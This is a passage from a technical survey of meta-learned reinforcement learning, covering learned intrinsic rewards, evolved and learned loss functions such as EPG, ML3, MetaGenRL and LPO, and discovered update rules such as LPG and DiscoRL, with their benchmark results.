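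### Do rewards encode what to do and policies how to do it?

If a policy with memory learns faster, the case for storing knowledge in a reward has to rest on something else. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* proposes that rewards hold knowledge about "what" an agent should strive for and policies hold knowledge about "how" to behave, so that rewards survive changes which break policies. The argument has three premises:

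1. The learned reward responds to what changes in the world, not to which action the agent took.
2. A new agent can find out by trial which of its own actions bring those changes about.
3. A policy is a choice among particular actions, so it fails when those actions come to mean something else.

In the paper's own tests, the reward learned in Random ABC helped agents with rearranged or additional moves, as well as agents that used Q-learning. Transferred policies did badly with rearranged moves.

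The first premise is true of some rewards and false of others. A full table of rewards over observations and actions can make a planner follow any policy at all, so a reward can be a policy in disguise. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the same thing happening in practice when a program infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. If the reward may depend on the action, the method's ideal solution is

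$$r(s,a) = \log \pi^{*}(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the expert's policy. An expert who goes right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time yields a reward of −0.11 for right and −2.30 for left, whatever lies to the right. When Fu and colleagues moved a wall in a maze, agents trained on such rewards kept trying to take the old route, which was now blocked. Rewards that depended only on the state led agents around the other side. With a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs, a reward based only on the state produced a new crawling gait and a score of 130. The expert-like policy from the intact robot scored −59, and training on the true reward scored 316.

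Two theorems relate learned rewards to the true reward. The first shows that if a learned reward gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every possible set of dynamics, it must depend on the state alone. The second shows that if both rewards depend only on the state, matching the optimal policy in one environment is enough to recover the true reward up to a constant, provided the environment's states are sufficiently connected. Both theorems concern agents that reach the optimum.

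A reward tuned by an outer loop may not transfer to a changed environment, even if it depends only on the state. The outer loop optimizes the reward to help a particular kind of learner, not to recover a true reward. In a maze, small bonuses on the cells of one route may work very well for this. But these bonuses encode the route, so they will mislead the agent if someone moves a wall.

The lifetime method puts some pressure on the reward network to reward outcomes rather than particular actions, because the reward has to work for policies that start out random and, in Key-Box, for objects that keep moving. But the history the network receives includes the agent's actions, which always had the same meaning during training, so it could have learned to reward "left" regardless of the result. The transfer tests indicate that it mostly didn't, but other networks trained with this method might.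 It is also unclear whether a reward is the best thing to learn, since *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* got slightly better results with a meta-learned advantage function than with a learned reward.

Non-stationary ABC is the best counterexample to the second premise. The penalty on the object that is currently most valuable is a poor guide to what the agent should do. It helps because policy-gradient learners are slow to change a settled policy. An agent that could switch at once would only lose reward by it. The part of the reward that encourages the agent to try C next transfers more easily to other learners, because it depends on what the agent has done so far and not on how it learns.

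That advice is a little hard to classify, because the line between "what" and "how" depends partly on which network has the memory. "Go to C" tells the policy what to do, but for the system as a whole, trying each uncertain object once and keeping the best is a method of exploring. The reward network carries out this method by storing information that the policy cannot, whereas RL² keeps the same strategy in its policy. The paper describes its method as a version of RL² that splits the parameters into $\theta$ and $\eta$, with policy gradient as the link between them.

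The third premise describes the usual way of writing a policy, but not the only one. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025) studies planning problems such as stacking blocks, where the available actions change with the number of objects. Its policies therefore classify transitions from one state to the next as good or bad, without using action names, and they generalise almost as well as policies from exact combinatorial methods. Such a policy would also still work if the actions were relabelled. However, the agent must know which state each action leads to, whereas an agent with a learned reward can find that out as it trains.

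Behaviour also reveals little about which reward produced it, even with unlimited data, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two rewards lead to the same softmax policy over optimal Q-values if and only if they differ only by potential-based shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. The behaviour of an agent that is still learning can distinguish some of these rewards, since shaping gives the agent a head start, but learning also introduces new ambiguities. In the bandit, for example, rewards that differed tenfold trained the same policy.

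The claim therefore holds only under certain conditions. The designer's objective has to concern outcomes, and the reward's inputs should describe outcomes and leave out action names. Training also has to vary whatever the reward should not encode, such as the position of the walls or the timing of a change. The new agent must be able to reach the same outcomes, and it should learn in roughly the same way and at roughly the same pace as the agents for which the reward was tuned, because an agent with very different weaknesses needs different help from its reward.

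### Reading a learned reward

When a recurrent network produces the reward, the easiest way to see what the reward encodes is to plot it along a few trajectories, as *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* does. For Random ABC, the paper sums the reward on the way to each object. This is safer than reading single steps, because most of the effect of any potential-based shaping cancels over a whole route.

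A reward with few parameters is easier to inspect. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) searched over rewards with twelve parameters. Each reward responds to four events in a grid world: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. One search used an evolution strategy and the other drew 120 rewards at random. The best reward from the evolutionary search gives about 0.16 for the first pickup of an episode, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first door or box, and nothing for repeats. Only the reward for new views recovers over time. This pattern suits the two training tasks, which both involve fetching a key and opening a door.

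| | Winner of the evolutionary search | Winner of the random search |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on new views | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Weight on pickups | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Weight on drops | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| Weight on doors and boxes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Average success while training, DoorKey | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Average success while training, UnlockPickup | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The two rewards score pickups and drops differently. In tests, Metoyer did not find the evolved reward better on either training task, but it did better on a third task that neither search had used.

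The weights are also a poor guide to what matters. The evolved reward puts its largest weight on drops, but among the 120 random rewards, those with a positive weight on drops scored worse on average than the rest (0.105 against 0.171). Those with a positive weight on doors and boxes scored higher (0.204 against 0.068). The evolution strategy may have kept the large weight on drops only because its best early candidates happened to have one.

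Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved schedules for weighting three hand-written bonuses over the course of training: one for having any effect on the world, one for novelty and one for being near the goal. People are thought to develop the corresponding drives in that order, the first two in infancy and the third in adolescence, but in the evolved schedules novelty dominated early training on both tasks. This resembles the "explore first" reward of Empty Rooms, but a schedule depends only on training time, so it cannot stop rewarding exploration in response to the agent finding the goal.

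The evidence is fairly weak, however. On one task, the best score appeared in the initial random population, and evolution never improved on it. Two of the four schedules found for that task then scored zero on seven of ten training runs.

Most recent tools for interpreting learned rewards are built for the reward models used to train language models, which learn from human preferences rather than from an outer loop. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model's internal activity into many features and uses GPT-4o to describe the texts that activate each one. One feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to privacy and respect. These descriptions show what correlates with a high or low reward, which may not be what causes it.

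Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared how much each component of a reward model appeared to add to the reward with how much the reward changed when Nadaf swapped that component's activity between the better and the worse answer. The comparison covered two reward models, with about 695 pairs of answers each. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so a component's apparent contribution did not predict its effect.

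Changing the inputs is more reliable, but it has limits too. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) combined such changes with maps of which inputs the reward is sensitive to, and found that some rewards relied on surprising information. The same methods were bad at predicting whether a reward would work in a new environment, because a reward's output can change a lot while the agents trained on it still do well. For a reward like the one from Non-stationary ABC, editing the episode count in its history would show whether the early penalty follows a timetable, and training new agents with swaps at other intervals would show how much that matters.

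## Evolved and learned loss functions

A learned reward can change the policy only through a hand-written learning algorithm. When the outer loop tunes the loss instead, it can also change the discount, the return estimate and the size of each step. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, point out that a learned reward is a special case of a learned loss.

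A loss can control the step size, because a steeper loss changes the policy faster. If it takes the agent's recent history as input, it can also push the agent away from what it has already tried. Reward is only one possible input, so a designer can leave it out and check whether agents still learn. However, most settings of $\eta$ are useless. A random reward at least gives the agent a consistent goal, whereas the gradient of a random loss may not move the policy toward any consistent goal.

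### Evolved Policy Gradients, step by step

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG), searched for a loss that trains new agents well on any task from a given family, such as one-legged robots that differ in body mass and friction. Their outer objective is the expected return of the policy at the end of its lifetime:

$$F(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task},\,\theta_0}\big[\, J(\theta_U) \,\big]$$

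where $\theta_0$ is a random initial policy and $\theta_U$ is the policy after $U$ steps of training with the loss $L_\eta$. Reward that the agent earns during training does not count. Exploration therefore costs nothing except time, unlike in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, where the outer objective covers the whole lifetime.

One epoch of the outer loop goes as follows.

1. The outer loop draws 64 noise vectors $\epsilon_v$ from a standard normal distribution and makes 64 perturbed copies of the loss, with parameters $\eta + \sigma\epsilon_v$.
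2. Each copy goes to four of 256 parallel workers. Every worker draws its own task from the family and starts a policy with random weights.
3. The policy acts in its task. Every 32 to 128 steps, depending on the family, it descends the gradient of its copy of the loss, using each step of new experience once.
4. After 8,192 to 65,536 steps, the worker plays three episodes with the final policy and reports the average return.
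5. The outer loop averages the four returns for each copy into a score $F_v$ and moves $\eta$ towards the perturbations that scored well.

Testing each copy on four tasks makes it less likely that a loss wins because it drew an easy task. The last step uses the evolution-strategies estimator:

$$\nabla_\eta\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[F(\eta + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[F(\eta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big] \approx \frac{1}{64\,\sigma}\sum_{v=1}^{64} F_v\,\epsilon_v$$

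This is the same method as in the policy gradient, with whole loss functions in place of actions. The perturbed parameters come from a normal distribution centred on $\eta$, and $\epsilon/\sigma$ is the direction in which moving the centre makes a given draw more probable. Draws that scored well get more weight. The outer loop only has to measure $F$, so it doesn't need to differentiate through thousands of training steps. It performs gradient ascent on an average of $F$ over nearby losses, which approaches $F$ as $\sigma$ shrinks.

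Suppose the loss has one parameter, perturbations are scaled by $\sigma = 0.1$, and the perturbations $+1$ and $-1$ lead to returns of 12 and 8. The estimate is $(12 - 8)/(2 \times 0.1) = 20$, the slope between the two points. Adding 1,000 to both returns would not change this estimate, but with perturbations of $1$ and $0.5$ it would add 7,500, so the estimator can be very noisy. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, reduce the noise by drawing perturbations in opposite pairs, which is called antithetic sampling. Houthooft and colleagues replace the returns with the ranks of the 64 losses, which also stops a few extreme returns from dominating the update.

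At the start of evolution, a random loss teaches the agents almost nothing, so the differences between the 64 scores would be mostly luck. To avoid this, the agents at first train on a mixture with an ordinary policy-gradient loss, such as PPO's:

$$\hat L = (1-\alpha)\,L_\eta + \alpha\, L_{\text{pg}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a mixing weight, not a step size, and it falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 of 5,000 epochs. The evolved loss begins as a small correction to an algorithm that already works, and the agents train on the evolved loss alone for the last 4,500 epochs.

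Running 256 workers for 5,000 epochs means training 1.28 million agents from scratch. For a family of simulated arms called RandomReacher, Houthooft and colleagues report about 196 million steps per worker, or about 50 billion in total. That is more steps than it took to discover DiscoRL's rule Disco57, although a step of a two-link arm takes much less computation to simulate.

### How the loss uses recent experience

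The loss network keeps a buffer of the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps and summarises it with temporal convolutions, which are small filters that slide along the sequence. Each filter in the first layer covers 8 consecutive steps and moves 7 steps at a time. Each filter in the second layer combines four neighbouring outputs of the first, so it covers 29 steps. A final layer reduces the result to 32 numbers that describe the recent past.

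A second network, with 16 hidden units, then computes a loss for each step in the latest batch. Its inputs are those 32 numbers, the state, the action, a flag for the end of an episode and the policy's current action probabilities. The action probabilities are essential because the policy's weights can affect the loss only through them. The loss also has a memory of 32 numbers, which gradient descent updates along with the policy. This memory can store information for longer than the buffer does.

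Houthooft and colleagues measured how strongly the loss for one step responded to each part of the buffer. The loss responded most to that step, but also to the rest of the buffer, including later steps. It can therefore score an action partly by what followed it, as a return does.

### Results on randomised robots

The tests used seven families of simulated robots in MuJoCo.

| Family | What varies between tasks | Reward given to the loss at test time | Lifetime in steps |
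|---|---|---|---|
| RandomHopper | Gravity, friction, body mass, limb thickness | No | 8,192 |
| RandomWalker | The same | No | 32,768 |
| RandomReacher | Lengths of the arm's links | No | 65,536 |
| Fetch | Target position, which the agent observes | No | 8,192 |
| DirectionalHopper | Whether forward or backward movement is rewarded | Yes | 8,192 |
| DirectionalHalfCheetah | The same | Yes | 8,192 |
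| GoalAnt | Target position and starting rotation | Yes | 16,384 |

New agents trained with the evolved loss learned faster than PPO agents and reached higher returns in all seven families. In the first four, only the PPO agents received rewards.

PPO was a weak baseline here. It had not previously trained on these robots, and Houthooft and colleagues acknowledge that such methods struggle when each update uses so few steps. They also describe their tuning of PPO as moderate. The results show that the loss contains much useful information about each family, but they don't show that it would beat PPO as a general learning algorithm. EPG's results were less exceptional when compared with methods that had also trained on the family. On DirectionalHalfCheetah, it did about as well as MAML, which learns a good starting policy, while RL², the recurrent policy with memory, solved the task almost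 immediately.

EPG also worked on a version of GoalAnt in which the robot returned to its starting point only after reaching the target. A PPO agent usually got stuck, and its return stayed near zero. Agents with the evolved loss learned to avoid getting stuck and reached the target repeatedly.

### Why a loss can work without reward

An agent can learn without receiving rewards if the loss can work out from other inputs how well the agent is doing. The simplest loss of this kind would be

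$$L_\eta = -\sum_i \hat R_\eta(\mathcal{D}, i)\, \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\hat R_\eta$ is the loss network's own estimate, from the states in the buffer $\mathcal{D}$, of how well things went after step $i$. This is the ordinary policy-gradient loss with an internal estimate in place of the return. EPG's loss does not have to take this form, but the formula shows that nothing mysterious is needed. In RandomHopper the reward is forward velocity, which the loss can infer from the robot's state. The outer loop did use rewards to score the final policies, and over thousands of epochs, information about what earns reward passed into $\eta$.

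A learned loss can omit reward from its inputs only if the same observations should earn the same reward in every task of the family. The tasks may differ in other ways if the agent's experience reveals the difference, as when a heavier body moves differently. In DirectionalHopper, the robot and its observations are identical whether the designer rewards hopping forward or backward, so a loss without reward as an input could do no better than chance at favoring the right direction. The last three families therefore include reward as an input. The account of GoalAnt is not entirely clear, since the loss receives the target's location according to one passage, but the location is not observed according to another.

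Houthooft and colleagues suggest using reward-free losses for robots that train in simulation, where reward is easy to measure, and then work in the real world, where it often isn't. The robot would then pursue the goal encoded in its loss. Later rewarding it for standing still would not change its behaviour, because its updates would not use the reward.

### What the evolved loss encodes

In DirectionalHopper, PPO agents often stopped improving early. Agents trained with the evolved loss tried hopping in both directions and in most cases settled on the correct one. Sharp dips in their return show this exploration. In GoalAnt, agents with the evolved loss learned to walk, tried several directions, including the one opposite the target, and then narrowed the search.

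The loss also learned to regulate the size of updates. Compared with a random loss from the first epoch, the final loss usually made smaller policy updates but occasionally made a very large one. On DirectionalHalfCheetah, a robot would speed up in one direction until its experience showed whether that direction was right. The loss then either reinforced the movement or produced one very large gradient that turned the robot around. The agents used the Adam optimiser, which cancels any constant scaling of the loss, but a gradient that is large compared with earlier ones still produces a large step. PPO also keeps updates small, but it does so with a hand-set limit and has no equivalent of the occasional large update.

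The gradients of the evolved loss had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with those of PPO's loss. Two unrelated gradients would have a correlation close to zero, because the policy network has more than 4,000 weights. The two losses therefore move the policy in fairly similar directions, even when the evolved loss receives no reward, but the remaining difference is large. The correlation does not show which part of that difference makes agents learn faster.

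When the outer loop evolved the initial policy together with the loss, agents often had lower returns at the start and higher returns at the end than agents with only an evolved loss. This is consistent with an outer objective that counts only the final return. The evolved initial policy helped most on RandomWalker, which needs little exploration, and much less on GoalAnt.

### Differentiating through the update

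Evolution strategies treat each lifetime as a single number. Two methods from 2019 instead differentiate through the policy's update, as LIRPG does for rewards. If $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta)$, then

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = -\alpha \left(\frac{\partial^2 L_\eta}{\partial\theta\,\partial\eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$$

The second derivative describes how changing $\eta$ alters the gradient that the policy follows. The two methods differ mainly in how they obtain the last factor, the direction that improves the objective return.

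Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (ML3), estimate the gradient of the task return from new episodes with the updated policy, or by differentiating through a learned model of the environment. Their loss network has two layers of 40 units. It receives states, actions, the policy's output and the goal, but no reward, so it relies on the same condition as EPG's reward-free losses. On a reaching arm and a four-legged robot that runs to a target, agents trained with the learned loss needed on average one fifth as many samples as PPO to reach 80% of task performance.

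In the more interesting experiments, Bechtle and colleagues gave the outer loop information that the agents never received. One task was to fit the frequency of a sine wave, where the usual squared error has many local minima that trap gradient descent. The outer loop scored each update by its distance from the true frequency and produced a loss with a single minimum, even though that loss takes only the data and the model's predictions as input. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, the outer objective included intermediate positions to aim for. New agents trained with the resulting loss reached the goal in a few updates without access to those positions, while a loss learned without them failed. The designer can therefore put hints about how to do the task in the outer objective and doesn't have to supply them again when training new agents.

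MetaGenRL, a method by Kirsch and colleagues, uses a critic to train a learned loss function. It builds on DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic on stored experience and moves the policy towards actions with high estimated value. MetaGenRL instead updates the policy with the learned loss, then adjusts the loss to increase the critic's estimate for the updated policy's action, $Q(s, \pi_{\theta'}(s))$, so evaluating an update requires no new episodes. Twenty agents share one loss and improve it while they learn, using 600,000 steps each, or 12 million in total.

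The loss is a recurrent network that reads an episode backwards, so it can evaluate each action using what came later. Its inputs are rewards, value estimates, the time step, the recorded actions and the policy's current actions, but not states. This is nearly the reverse of EPG's reward-free losses. Without states, the loss can store little about a particular task's goal, so most of what it learns must be about how to learn from rewards. It can also train agents with different bodies and observations.

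These are mean returns of new agents on environments the meta-learned methods had already trained on. Brackets show the second environment in each training pair.

| | Cheetah (Hopper) | Hopper (Cheetah) | Cheetah (Lunar Lander) | Lunar Lander (Cheetah) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 2,185 | 2,439 | 2,552 | 258 |
| EPG | −571 | 20 | −701 | −707 |
| RL² | 5,180 | 289 | 2,218 | 283 |
| PPO | 1,455 | 1,894 | 1,455 | 187 |
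| DDPG with later improvements | 8,315 | 2,718 | 8,315 | 288 |

In every column, MetaGenRL scored above PPO but below DDPG, which is human-designed. EPG's scores were very low, but the test conditions put it at a disadvantage. Kirsch and colleagues allowed it up to a billion steps of meta-training, about a tenth of what the original settings imply for RandomHopper. They evolved its losses on lifetimes of about 8,200 steps and then used them for a million steps, although EPG's losses were already known to break down beyond the lifetime they had evolved for. EPG was also designed for variations on one robot, not for two unrelated environments.

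On Lunar Lander, some new agents trained with MetaGenRL's loss got stuck early in training, and longer meta-training made this worse. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that once the twenty agents used for meta-training had become competent, the loss was no longer updated on data from untrained agents and lost its ability to train them. EPG avoids this problem because it starts every worker with a random policy in every epoch, but this is also part of why it needs so much computation.

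### What survives in recent work

EPG, ML3 and MetaGenRL are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Lu and colleagues noted that EPG beat PPO on average but with much larger variance, that MetaGenRL did not improve on DDPG, and that neither had led to a new algorithm that people could write down. Their own method, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), keeps EPG's outer loop, with evolution strategies and final returns, but tunes only one term of the loss. For each action, the agent maximises

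$$\rho A - f_\eta(\rho, A)$$

where $A$ is the action's advantage and $\rho$ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The learned term $f_\eta$ penalises large changes, and PPO corresponds to one particular choice of it. The network's design ensures that $f_\eta$ is never negative and that it is zero and flat at $\rho = 1$. Under these conditions, exact maximisation never lowers the return and eventually reaches the best possible one.

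The restriction also removes the need for EPG's gradual handover. Close to the old policy, the penalty vanishes and the agent follows the ordinary policy gradient, so even a random $f_\eta$ initially moves the agent in a sensible direction. Lu and colleagues also initialized $f_\eta$ near PPO's version. LPO outperformed PPO on simulated robots, and its network was simple enough for them to plot the learned function and write a formula with the same main features.

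*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used LPO as a test case to compare ways of finding such functions. Evolved networks did better than formulas proposed by a language model on the tasks used for the search, but worse on new tasks. The language model needed to propose only tens of candidates, but it had to start from a good existing algorithm and failed when the function had many inputs. Each result comes from a single run of the outer loop, so the ranking is tentative.

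In 2026, the outer loop often evolves code instead of network weights. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* scores each program with 25 complete training runs, and one generation takes about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs. The two best programs did better than PPO on Swimmer (248 and 220 against 95) and much worse on Walker2d (1,604 and 1,298 against 3,163). The score is the highest return at any point in training, so it doesn't fall if the policy later gets worse. Many of the learning curves do decline after their peak, which EPG's final-return objective would have penalised.

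Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, apply the same idea to training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They start from GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, and let a larger model propose and test 63 variants. The best variant raised a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, AIME 2025, where the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, a difference of five problems out of 30. The search also selected variants by this weighted average, so the best variant's score is somewhat inflated. On the three largest benchmarks, scores changed by between −0.4 and +1.2 points.

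Researchers also still differentiate through an update, though often for smaller tasks, such as setting the single loss coefficient in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Fewer methods have kept the reward-free loss, and LPO and the variants of GRPO all need reward to compute advantages. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning (2025)* is closer to EPG's idea, since its agents learn from a comparison with an expert's behaviour, and evolution guided by a language model finds the function that turns this comparison into a reward.

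## Discovered update rules

MetaGenRL and LPO learn how to change a policy, but both rely on a hand-designed estimate of future reward, which is a critic in MetaGenRL and advantages in LPO. An outer loop can learn this part as well, so that it determines both what an agent predicts about each state and how those predictions change the policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) did this with a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

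### Learned Policy Gradient

An LPG agent has two outputs for every state. One is the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The other is a prediction vector $y_\theta(s)$ of 30 non-negative numbers that sum to one, and nobody specifies what these numbers stand for. For each step of experience, the rule receives

$$x_t = \big[\, r_t,\; d_t,\; \gamma,\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),\; y_\theta(s_t),\; y_\theta(s_{t+1}) \,\big]$$

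where $r_t$ is the objective reward and $d_t$ marks the end of an episode. The state and the action are missing from this list. The rule gets only the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, so it can train agents with any kind of observation and any number of actions.

A recurrent network processes 20 steps at a time, from the last to the first, so its output for one step can depend on everything that followed within those 20. It produces a number $\hat\pi_t$ and a target vector $\hat y_t$ for each step. The agent then moves $\theta$ in the direction

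$$\hat\pi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; c\, \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s_t) \,\|\, \hat y_t\big)$$

averaged over a batch. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient with $\hat\pi_t$ in place of the return. The second pulls the prediction towards its target, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and $c$ sets how much this counts.

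A standard actor-critic algorithm fits this template. If $y$ encoded a value estimate $v(s)$, the rule could set $\hat\pi_t = r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$ and choose $\hat y_t$ to encode $r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1})$. Updating an estimate from a later estimate is called bootstrapping, and LPG needs some form of it because most of its training episodes last longer than 20 steps. Suppose a reward arrives at step 100. Only the last block of 20 steps contains it, so on the first pass the rule can use it to change only the predictions for states in that block. On the next pass, the preceding block ends at a state whose prediction has changed, so the rule can update the predictions in that block too. The reward can affect predictions in the first block on the fifth pass at the earliest.

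This makes the rule hard to discover. The targets $\hat y$ affect behaviour only once the rule uses $y$ to compute $\hat\pi$, and using $y$ helps only once the targets have put something useful into it, but a random rule does neither. Oh and colleagues found meta-training very unstable without extra terms in the outer objective that reward varied actions and predictions and penalise large values of $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$. They also had to let a separate process choose each agent's step size and $c$ according to its final return. With fixed values, one environment might need larger $\hat\pi$ and another smaller, so their meta-gradients would conflict. Choosing the settings this way takes many lifetimes of experience, so anyone who trains a new agent with the finished rule has to choose them by hand.

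The outer loop ran 960 lifetimes in parallel, for about 10 billion steps in total, in 15 small environments. Ten were grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid. In the other five, the agent's first action determined whether it received 1 or −1 at the end of a chain of 5 to 50 steps. The outer objective was the return at the end of a lifetime, but the outer loop differentiated through only five updates at a time and scored the policy after every five updates. Five updates covered 6,400 steps, while a lifetime lasted 1 million to 30 million steps.

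LPG beat A2C on most of the 15 environments, but it had the advantage of having trained on them. A more informative comparison is with a version that Oh and colleagues meta-trained to learn only $\hat\pi$, with value estimates from a standard hand-written method. Meta-training was stable even without the extra terms, but the resulting rule was much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. At least in these environments, most of LPG's advantage came from learning what to predict.

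### How the prediction vector came to resemble a value function

To find out what $y$ meant, the team froze a policy in a new grid world and let LPG update only the predictions. Some of the 30 numbers in $y$ became large near rewarding objects and then in the surrounding states, in a pattern much like that of the true values.

They then trained a small network to recover the true values from $y$ and tested it on ten grid worlds it had not seen. At the discount LPG had used, 0.995, its estimates were almost as accurate as those based on a value function learned in the standard way. At lower discounts, down to 0.9, they were more accurate, partly because thirty numbers per state can hold much more information about several horizons than the single number a value function provides.

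In another test of LPG, two randomly initialised prediction vectors converged to almost the same values across 128 grid worlds. Standard value learning is proven to converge on small problems like these, but LPG has no such proof, so its predictions could in principle have cycled or diverged.

These tests are good evidence that LPG learned something like a value function, but its design favored this result more than the phrase "no preset meaning" suggests. A small shared network compresses $y_\theta(s_t)$ and $y_\theta(s_{t+1})$ into a single number each before the recurrent network receives them. The rule therefore works with a reward, a discount and one number each for the current and next state, the same quantities used in ordinary value learning. The compression also means that the rule may be unable to use all the information about different horizons that the regression found in $y$.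 The outer loop used a conventional value function to reduce noise in the meta-gradient, although the finished rule had no access to it.

Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) discovered its update rule in toy environments, but the rule could also train agents to play Atari games. These agents reached superhuman scores on 14 games, though they performed worse than A2C overall. The rule worked better when it was learned from more environments, which suggested that adding still more would improve it further.

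### DiscoRL: the same idea on full-sized games

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) learns an update rule from standard benchmark games instead of toy environments. A large population of agents trains in parallel, each in its own environment, and all of them share one rule, a neural network called the meta-network that starts with random weights. The meta-network takes in the agents' actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for their policies and predictions. Each agent moves its outputs towards those targets. The outer loop then estimates how well the updated agents perform and differentiates through their updates to adjust the meta-network so that it improves their performance.

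DiscoRL's agents have more outputs than LPG's. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) lists them for the released rule: a policy, 600 numbers without a preset meaning, further outputs for each possible action, and a value estimate. The value estimate has its usual meaning and its own hand-written loss, so in this respect DiscoRL starts with more human knowledge than LPG did. The meta-network has two recurrent parts. One processes stretches of experience, as LPG's does. The other, which LPG lacks, keeps a memory across updates for the agent's whole lifetime.

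There are two main versions of the rule, named after the number of environments used to discover them:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 57 Atari games | The same, plus 16 ProcGen games and 30 DMLab tasks |
| Reported scale of discovery | About 600 million steps per game | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |

ProcGen games generate new levels at random, and DMLab tasks take place in 3D worlds. Both scale figures come from *GREMLIN*, and Luo gives the same figure for Disco103. LPG needed 16 cores of an older chip for about 24 hours, so Disco103 took 320 times as many core-hours. The number of steps grew much less, from about 10 billion for LPG to 34 billion for Disco57. The agents probably account for most of the extra compute because they are much larger and learn from images. Their lifetimes ran from 20 to 200 million steps, and the team needed several techniques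 to fit the meta-gradients into memory.

DiscoRL performs at or near the top on its training games. Oh and colleagues report that it outperforms or is competitive with the best existing methods across their benchmarks, and Luo describes Disco103 as state of the art on Atari and ProcGen. The agents in these tests start from scratch, so the scores measure learning, but the outer loop had already tuned the update rule on the same games, including both Atari and ProcGen for Disco103. Hand-designed algorithms have some of the same advantage on Atari, where researchers have spent a decade developing them. Disco57 and Disco103 also did well on games that neither had trained on, which is harder to explain by tuning.

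These results come from large agents trained for a long time. *GREMLIN* used Disco103 to train small networks for 4 million steps on four Atari games from its training set, with the console's memory as input instead of images. The table shows average scores over five agents. DQN is a standard deep version of Q-learning, and the untrained rule is a meta-network with random weights.

| Game | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
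|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*Bert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

On Breakout, the rule was hardly better than random weights. These scores don't contradict the published Atari results, because that evaluation gave each agent 200 million steps and a large convolutional network. But they suggest that the rule's advantage over older algorithms depends on training agents similar to those used for discovery.

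### What DiscoRL's predictions and memory contain

Oh and colleagues found that the predictions track events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and the future entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions. Predicting large rewards overlaps with what a value function provides, but predicting entropy adds information about the agent's own future behaviour. The entropy prediction might indicate that the agent is approaching a state where it hasn't settled on an action, so an update there could make a difference. This explanation is a guess, because the finding shows only that the predictions carry the information. The analysis covered Disco57, so Disco103's predictions may mean something else.

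The evidence about the lifetime memory is better for Disco103. Luo trained agents on Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, and multiplied all rewards by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000, which does not change the best policy. With the memory working normally, agents scored at least 0.8 (where 1 is perfect play) over the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents reached that level only with multipliers of 1 or more.

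Luo also gave new agents a memory from agents that had already trained for 400 updates. The new agents all received rewards multiplied by 0.001:

| Source of the memory | Memory can keep changing | Luo restores it after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the same rewards | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Agent with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

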